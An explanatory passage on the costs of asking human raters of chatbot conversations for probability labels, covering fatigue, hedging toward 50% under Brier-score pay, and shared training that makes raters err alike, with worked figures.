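A probability field adds one more decision to every pair, and Liu, Wang and colleagues name exhaustion as a common cause of poor labels. When Katya's next job was to evaluate chatbot conversations, she started on a Sunday evening and kept going until she had to sleep. If the extra question made a careful rater click at random on 5% of pairs, the labels would lose about 10% of their value, more than three times the loss from the five seconds it takes to answer.

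Training can also teach raters to give probabilities near 50% even when they are more confident. This may feel safe after repeated feedback about overconfidence, especially if their pay depends on the Brier score. Suppose rater B responds to a course by saying 60% on every pair. The project can no longer tell B's strong judgments from guesses, and the worth of B's labels falls from 0.32 back to 0.16.

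A shared course may also make raters think alike. If a course raised the accuracy of three independent raters from 70% to 73% each but taught them to make the same mistakes, the accuracy of their majority vote would fall from 78.4% to 73%.
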